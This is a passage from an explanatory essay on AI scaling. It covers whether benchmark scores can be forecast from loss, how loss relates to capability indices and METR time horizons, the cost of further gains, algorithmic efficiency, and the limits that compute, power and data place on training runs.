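Schaeffer and colleagues found that results on multiple-choice questions are no easier to forecast, even though the model only has to pick an option. They tested five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks (standard tests). For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores followed training compute.

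Researchers first scored each model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. On about 90 per cent of the questions, the correlation between these scores and compute was above 0.75. That share fell to 40 per cent when they counted only the probability the model gave to the available options, rescaled to add up to one. It fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

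Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, with most of the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. It picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 10 per cent and the same wrong option 12 per cent. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3, as a scaling law would predict, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also need to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes.

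Schaeffer's team tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, but it did not restore the link with compute. This limits Schaeffer's own earlier reply, because it suggests that harsh scoring is not the whole problem.

### Forecasting the score directly

An unpredictable question can still belong to a predictable test, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. In December 2025 a team at Apple showed how far this goes. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a law that goes straight from compute to the score:

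−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The scores in the ten-token column above follow the same form, since their negative logarithm is 10L, which halves with every row. A power law can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

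The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on SciQ, which tests science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics problems. Predicting the score directly worked better than predicting the loss first and converting it into a score, because the errors of those two steps compound.

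These results are good evidence against the view that task performance is too erratic to predict. Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025) among those who have called it noisy and unreliable. But the Apple team controlled the training recipe and trained every model itself, whereas Schaeffer's team compared models from different developers on individual questions. The largest Apple run also used only about a sixteenth of Chinchilla's compute.

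The team left out of the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. This matters for the emergence debate because a developer can use the law to estimate how fast a score will climb only once it has started to rise. If no small model has passed that cutoff, the developer has no data to fit, and those are the cases in which a large model's score could come as a surprise.

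OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's programming ability by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes much more smoothly than the success rate itself. They noted that results on an individual problem could get worse with scale while the average improved.

### The same loss, very different scores

No single test can measure progress for long, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This kind of index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores about 150. Anthropic has its own internal version, the AECI.

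In December 2026, Kaplan compared the AECI with the losses OpenAI had just published. The table gives his figures as IT之家 reported them. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, which are close to his for o1 and two points lower for o3.

| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI | Epoch AI's public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
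| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o. Epoch gives a rate of 6 points a year for the best models that don't reason at length before answering, and at that rate the gain would have taken more than two and a half years. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

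METR instead measures ability by time horizon, the length of software task a model completes half the time, where length is how long a human programmer needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon grew eightfold and OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold, although the loss fell by less than 0.01.

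Loss still matters. Of the two models in the table without long reasoning, GPT-4.5 has lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. OpenAI's post-training also improved in the nine months between them, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The table shows that reinforcement learning can then add at least as much again, and no pretraining law predicts that gain.

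Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a sharply lower loss and a markedly higher AECI than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Loss and ability, which moved separately in 2024, seem to have improved together in 2026.

### Mathematics at 0.76

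Pachocki makes the strongest case that a model's abilities depend on its loss. In his account for OpenAI, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning productively at about 0.91. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When its researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that some of them had long thought about began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. One possible reason for the sudden run of results is that small gains in accuracy at each step compound over a long proof. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each right 98 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about 2 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it succeeds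 about 37 per cent of the time. Real models can correct their mistakes, so their success depends less strictly on per-step accuracy.

Mowshowitz believes the story but doubts that the lower loss explains the proofs. He points out that almost everything about the models was improving at once, so the fact that the proofs arrived at a loss of 0.76 doesn't establish what caused them. OpenAI could test this by giving an older base model the same later training as the new one and posing the same problems to both, but it has published no such comparison.

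Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted this pattern. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which ability would fall where. Pachocki also does not know which abilities will come next. A developer in that position can forecast that its next model will be better, and perhaps by how much on average, but it cannot promise the public a particular ability.

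### Has progress in abilities sped up?

By most measures, lower prediction error has brought the promised abilities, though the timing of the gains doesn't match the drop in error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the later ones. For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

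Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on conditions like these. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They may therefore overstate how much AI progress sped up in other areas.

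An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the start of the ECI's faster growth to April 2024. That was five months before the first reasoning models came out, so the date is only approximate. Either way, the ECI began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began falling about seven times as fast, by Cotra and Denain's estimate, but the ECI and METR's capability index kept to their previous trends.

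On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's loss and its results on the capability indices, which the Swedish technology site Techkoll summarised in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that a model's score depends partly on how well it predicts each token and partly on how well it uses many tokens in a row, for example to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The indices reflect both skills because they let models write as much as they need, while the loss reflects only the first. OpenAI may have improved mainly the second skill until 2025 and relied more on the first in 2026, in which case the indices could keep rising at a steady pace while the loss suddenly dropped.

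The explanation fits the table above, where o1 outscores GPT-4o although the two models have the same loss. But it is still a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. The straight line on the ECI may also reflect how the index is built, because its statistical model determines how far apart two models' scores are. The line therefore doesn't prove that ability grew at a constant rate.

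nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, complicates the history further by separating the companies. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The pseudonymous blogger suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning, at different times. METR has judged that AI-assisted research accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. If either is right, the public saw faster progress for reasons that the 2020 and 2022 laws do not cover.

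### Tests and real work

All of this concerns benchmarks, and people who heard Altman's promise were presumably hoping for help with their own work. METR has listed ways its tasks differ from that work, which Witkin repeats in *Against the METR graph*: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely. It estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Lee notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

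In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks vastly overestimate the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He compares these forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his calculations, estimates derived from the ECI are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Benjamin Todd, one of the forecasters he criticises, had used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

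The best reply is that METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may finish the same task up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If the full tenfold difference applies, the models do only about three or four times worse on real work than the benchmarks imply.

The rest of the reply concerns how quickly growth could close the gap. Among the models METR tested, each five-point increase in ECI score went with a doubling of the length of task they could complete with 80 per cent success. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, would close in less than two years. With the timing corrected, it would take about seven months. Naam accepts the principle and grants that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

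But he also says that the gap is widening, and this is the more serious part of his case. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, real work will fall further behind the benchmarks instead of following them after a delay. Five months at one company is a short record, though, and in October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, twice the share in March. The 80 per cent measure is also very sensitive to small changes in reliability, because the agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On these rough figures, raising success on 16-minute tasks from 80 to 85 per cent would increase the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time to nearly half an hour.

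Naam is therefore probably right that the charts overstate how long a task people can safely hand to an AI today. His evidence that AI is also improving more slowly at real work is weaker, since agents doubled their success on the longer tasks in seven months.

Customers' behaviour offers another, indirect check. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, reports that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Businesses evidently found the stronger models worth using more. To test whether use grew fastest where the benchmarks had improved most, the paper compares the growth in each department's use with the gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many kinds of job. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34. Even if it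 is real, differences in benchmark gains account for only about an eighth of the variation in usage growth, and with so few departments a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

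## How much more does each further gain cost?

Some critics accept that larger models keep getting better but object to the cost. They argue that if loss falls only as a small power of compute, each further gain multiplies the cost, until no company or country could afford it. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to reducing total loss with fixed training methods, and developers have been improving their methods quickly.

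### The price of halving the loss

Under a power law with exponent α, dividing the loss by k takes k^(1/α) times the resources. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, and 2^20, or about a million, times with an exponent of 0.05. In 2025, the computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi based a critique of language models on this calculation. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) compared the models with numerical methods for solving equations, whose errors also shrink as a power of the effort.

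| Method | Exponent | Resources to cut the error by 10 per cent | Resources to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grid method | 2 | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |
| Random sampling (Monte Carlo) | 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| Language model, better case | 0.1 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times |
| Language model, worse case | 0.05 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times |

Specialists in these methods already consider fourfold poor. Succi and colleagues conclude that the growth of language models faces no wall but is unsustainable, especially in its energy use. They define a wall as a negative exponent, at which more data would make the model worse. Altman's "there is no wall" is true in that sense, but an investor can't use it to estimate what the next improvement will cost.

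The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a related puzzle in his essay *The Scaling Paradox*. The laws that inspired the rush to scale show very poor returns, yet AI improved quickly while developers scaled it up. Part of the answer is that developers increased their inputs enormously. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it takes five years or less to reach the thousandfold increase needed to halve an error.

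Succi and colleagues also give a reason to expect small exponents, based on a theory Jared Kaplan helped develop. Suppose the data vary in d independent directions, and a model divides that space into small cells and fits a linear rule inside each one. Halving the width of the cells divides the squared error by 16 but takes 2^d times as many cells, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of cells. With 40 directions, the exponent is 0.1. With 100 directions, roughly the figure they give for language models, the exponent is 0.04, and halving the loss takes 33 million times the resources.

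They conclude that any dataset with more than 40 such directions is "doomed to unsustainability". But they also call 4/d a lower bound on the exponent, so the exponent could be larger, and halving the error would then take fewer resources.

### Which loss should a developer try to halve?

Halving total loss is the wrong target because part of that loss is irreducible. For example, the best possible forecaster of fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.69, and no computer can halve that. By the published Chinchilla formula, loss can never fall below 1.69, so no increase in compute, even a millionfold one, could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94.

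Developers can halve only the reducible loss. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the compute exponent for this loss as the product of the parameter and data exponents divided by their sum. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the result is 0.154, so halving the reducible loss once takes about 91 times the compute, and halving it twice takes about 8,300 times. Epoch AI's researchers refitted the constants, which raises the exponent to 0.178 and lowers those figures to about 49 and 2,400.

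Succi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They calculated that the effective exponent of the total loss starts at about a third, the value they take from Chinchilla, and falls towards zero as the model grows and the floor makes up more of the loss. Even a floor of only 1 per cent of the starting loss would make up most of the loss once the dataset passed about a million units. They infer that the steeper exponent has no bearing on models of today's size.

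The calculation is right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it again measures the fall in total loss. The effective exponent falls because most of the remaining loss is unpredictability that no method could remove, so it would fall even for an ideal learner. But this is only part of their case. They also argue that what matters is how fast the error falls for a given increase in resources. Each halving takes 49 to 91 times as much compute, which is far below a million times, but nobody could repeat that increase many times with today's methods and hardware.

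### What is a small gain worth?

Hemant Shukla's personal essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the argument to test scores rather than loss. Shukla plotted results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95 per cent. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 3 points at 10^26 FLOP and less than one point beyond 10^27. Shukla concluded that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

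The fit is too weak to support that conclusion. Shukla based the curve on just two models, and Anthropic had not published the training compute of one of them. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although in Hoffmann's formula it is the exponent for parameters. Gains also shrink near the top of any test with a maximum score. A model that goes from 90 to 95 per cent gains only 5 points but makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a lot to a business that pays someone to catch them.

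Shukla was more accurate about where progress would come from. He expected the next breakthroughs to come from more efficient designs, better post-training and longer thinking, which would lift models above the curve without more training compute.

OpenAI's loss figures are a better guide to the value of small gains. From GPT-3.5 to the model that began solving open mathematical problems, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, a 23 per cent reduction. That would take about 200 times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, or about 14 times with an exponent of 0.1. Over the same period the models went from holding a conversation to doing original mathematics. Later training contributed much of that improvement, but the models became far more useful without the loss being halved, so the compute needed to halve it is a poor measure of whether scaling is worthwhile.

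A small gain can still justify only so much spending. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and 500 million people use the model. The run costs $20 per person, and a modest improvement might easily be worth that. A run with 100 times the compute, at the same price per operation, would cost $1 trillion, or $2,000 per person. For the investment to remain worthwhile, either each gain must be worth far more than the last or the price of a gain must fall. Altman asserted the first in 2025 but gave no measurements.

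### How fast do better methods lower the price?

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed set of chips could do in the second year what would have taken six times as many chips in the first. Effective compute would grow a hundredfold in about two and a half years (log 100 ÷ log 6) with no new hardware. A hundredfold increase is slightly more than is needed to halve the reducible loss, according to the published Chinchilla constants.

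Lu built this kind of improvement into the scaling law. He distinguishes logical compute, the amount of model training used in the law, from the time and electricity that training takes. The ratio of logical compute to these resources depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the model's design, and how fully the software uses the chips. If the ratio doubles at regular intervals, a constant yearly budget buys more logical compute every year. The table applies his formula to the Chinchilla compute exponent of 0.154, starting from a model that used one year's budget and adding up the compute of later years.

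| Rate of efficiency gain | Years to halve the reducible loss on a constant yearly budget |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law | 10 |
| Doubling every 16 months, measured for image recognition from 2012 to 2019 | 7.4 |
| Sixfold a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues | 2.8 |

These results depend heavily on the exponent. Lu used 0.063 in his own chart, at which a halving takes about 60,000 times the compute. The first row would then be 60,000 years and the last 6.5 years.

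Lu argues that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency, and the first row of the table shows why. Larger budgets can replace these doublings for a time, but only if they grow as steeply as the power law implies. If efficiency keeps multiplying at a steady rate, the falling price of compute roughly offsets the growing amount needed for each gain, and the reducible loss halves at nearly regular intervals. With steady progress in methods, a small exponent therefore makes improvement slow but not necessarily unaffordable, although Succi and colleagues treat the exponent as decisive.

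Published rates of efficiency gain measure different things. Lu cites a finding from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that the cost of running a model with GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or roughly 17-fold a year. As Lu acknowledges, this rate isn't comparable with an estimate of training efficiency. It measures the cost of using a model, which developers can lower by training small models for longer.

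A sixfold yearly gain also cannot go on indefinitely. After ten years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10^18, less than the smallest training runs in Marin's Delphi series. Progress might continue at that rate for several more years, but a claim that it will continue for decades would assume that algorithms can improve without limit, and there is less evidence for that than for the claims about compute.

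### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent gains in capabilities. IT之家 reported him as saying that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's coauthor on the 2020 scaling paper, made a similar statement the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI and that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

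Better methods plausibly contributed more than extra training compute to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, as Kaplan says. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. With DeepMind's 2022 methods, the formula predicts that this increase would lower the total loss from 1.94 to 1.80. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, four years of it would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1,300.

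This objection most weakens Altman's logarithm formula, because he counted compute and data as resources but not methods. If methods have produced most of the recent gains, the formula leaves out the largest term, and two developers with equal resources can end up with very different models. The objection doesn't weaken Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast in the same way, because he counted better algorithms separately from physical compute. It also doesn't affect the claim that a bigger model does better than a smaller one built with the same methods. The Claude range still runs from smaller pretrained models to larger ones, with the strongest released model, Fable 5.2, at the large end.

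The disclosure covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, but it doesn't give the compute of the company's largest model or of the unreleased ones in Kaplan's charts. Training compute also normally excludes the experiments researchers run to find better methods, which may use a lot of computing power. A company could therefore need enormous computing power to make progress even if no single training run was especially large. McCandlish said that compute remained an important foundation for AI research.

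The disclosure may have helped Anthropic with investors, who like to hear that a company gets more from its computers than its rivals do. But McCandlish also argued for regulating large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This suggests that the disclosure was not merely self-promotion.

### Do better methods depend on scale?

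Kaplan's comparison treats compute and algorithms as separate causes, but they may not be separate. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Their main example was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer.

Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small compute budget, but as compute grows, the old design's loss falls with an exponent of 0.04 and the new one's with an exponent of 0.05. At 10,000 times the small budget, the new design does as well as the old one would at 100,000 times, so researchers record a tenfold gain in efficiency. At 100 million times the small budget, they record a hundredfold gain, with no further change to the design. Crediting all of that gain to better algorithms overlooks the added compute that made the new design worth having.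 On this view, scale contributed more to recent progress than Kaplan's statement suggests, and a developer that stopped adding compute would see its algorithmic progress slow as well.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small in the figures AI companies use internally. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that model with 2025 methods might take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the corrected gain 2.5-fold.

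The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. The same bias could be very large over a decade in which compute grew by many powers of ten. Davidson's conclusion is reasonable if companies measure their progress every few months, but he is guessing that they do and asks them to publish the data.

The dispute also affects the estimate that a hundredfold gain would take two and a half years with no new hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated their rate of sixfold a year from a period when training compute was growing fast. If the rate with fixed hardware were threefold a year, the same gain would take a little over four years, and if it were twofold, nearly seven.

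### Does research get more expensive too?

Better methods come from research, which costs money. Many models use a single number, r, for the returns to this research. Davidson defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort put into research. If r is 1, ten times the effort makes algorithms ten times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes them only about three times as efficient. r matters most if AI takes over the research, because better AI would then supply more research effort. In the simplest models, progress then speeds up by itself when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

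Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns too, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each gain in a self-sustaining loop leads to another of equal size, a loop five times too weak would turn an initial doubling into a total of 1.25 doublings before it stops. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he warns that he may be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of its own research tasks showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of them but completing none on its own.

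Running more copies of the same AI may not solve the problem. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looked at experiments with many agents working in parallel. Adding agents made the work faster, but the gains in solving harder problems shrank quickly and may stop altogether. He concedes that the experimental evidence is thin.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the one before, even though progress has accelerated, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, developers spend less each year to train a model of a given ability but more on the research that makes this possible.

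METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is the main evidence on the other side. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This counts against Naam's statement in September that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration, but a doubling of speed is well short of a runaway loop, and METR used Anthropic's internal index, while the public index showed no such change in 2026.

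Some readers suspected that money explained the result better than AI did. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both METR's view of training runs and the sceptics' view of the whole company could be right if Anthropic used most of its new chips for experiments and for running the agents that help with research.

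In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much more research effort each gain now takes at Anthropic, which they would need to know to decide between Naam's account and METR's.

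## Can the supply of computing power, data and money keep growing?

Sutskever's warning that developers would run short of text could apply equally to chips, electricity and money. Forecasters have tried to predict when each shortage will come. The supply of chips has since grown faster than they expected, and the nearest limit is now how quickly spending can rise.

### Four limits on one training run

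The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by then. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that was then the standard for AI.

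| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

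To estimate how much power a training run in 2030 would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts at the time.

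Delay matters because a model learns from text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Chips can process the text within a batch in parallel, but they must work through the batches, and the model's layers, one at a time. Beyond a certain size, larger batches do little to speed up training. A bigger model has more layers and needs more batches, so at some scale it can't finish training in nine months no matter how many chips the developer buys.

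Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would be the first constraint and chips the second. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

### How the forecast has fared

Epoch AI calculated that the 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to total about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, after the stock had tripled in a year. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million during 2027, about three years before the run would need it.

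Individual sites have grown quickly too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI expected to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. If those chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Extending the fourfold trend from GPT-4's release gives a training run of about half that size by now.

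Epoch AI does not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects two sites with more than 3 million H100-equivalents each around the start of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing at its recent rate after that, it would reach 20 million H100-equivalents around mid-2029.

It is less clear whether anyone has used this capacity for a single enormous run. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was almost exactly on the fourfold trend when xAI released it in July 2025, but the trend line has since risen about sevenfold. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. They may also have chosen to use their chips for other work, as Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest.

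GPT-5 shows how a shortage of chips can slow growth without stopping it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would use at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company must increase its capacity tenfold a year. OpenAI was increasing its capacity about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

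The power forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes the original forecast of 6 GW. OpenAI's total data centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027.

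### When does the text run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) extrapolates the growth of training sets and compares it with an estimate of the total stock of public human text. It projects that training sets will match that stock in size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra text.

In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion, counting only text that projects such as Common Crawl have already collected, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private text included. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, so developers could use roughly 30 times as much. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model trained on 30 times the text should also have 30 times the parameters,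 which takes 900 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in about five years.

Much of the web is not worth training on, however. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, leaves out about 85 per cent of the text its makers started with. If developers discarded the same share of the indexed web, they would have 75 trillion tokens left, enough for a Chinchilla-style run of about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The fourfold trend reached that level in 2026, the first year of the forecast window.

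Most developers have probably not hit this limit yet. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs about 18 trillion tokens. Even at 100 tokens per parameter, it would need only about 40 trillion.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer who can never get more than 500 trillion tokens cannot reduce loss below 1.72, however large the model becomes. That is about 0.03 above the formula's minimum of 1.69, which assumes unlimited data and model size. Chinchilla's loss was 1.94, so the developer could still remove seven-eighths of the avoidable error. With only 15 trillion tokens, loss would stop at about 1.77, which still allows most of the possible improvement. These figures are rough because the formula's constants come from much smaller runs.

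### Reusing text and making more of it

Developers can also train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes help less and less. Eventually, more passes make the model worse at predicting new text. In the experiments in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), loss on unseen text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes at a fixed model size and then rose, while loss on the training text kept falling because the model was memorising it. Larger models reached that point in fewer passes, which makes it harder to compensate for scarce text by increasing model size.

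This makes the top of Epoch AI's range for data look too high. To illustrate how 20,000 trillion tokens might be possible, Epoch AI assumed ten passes over the same material and counted each pass as new data.

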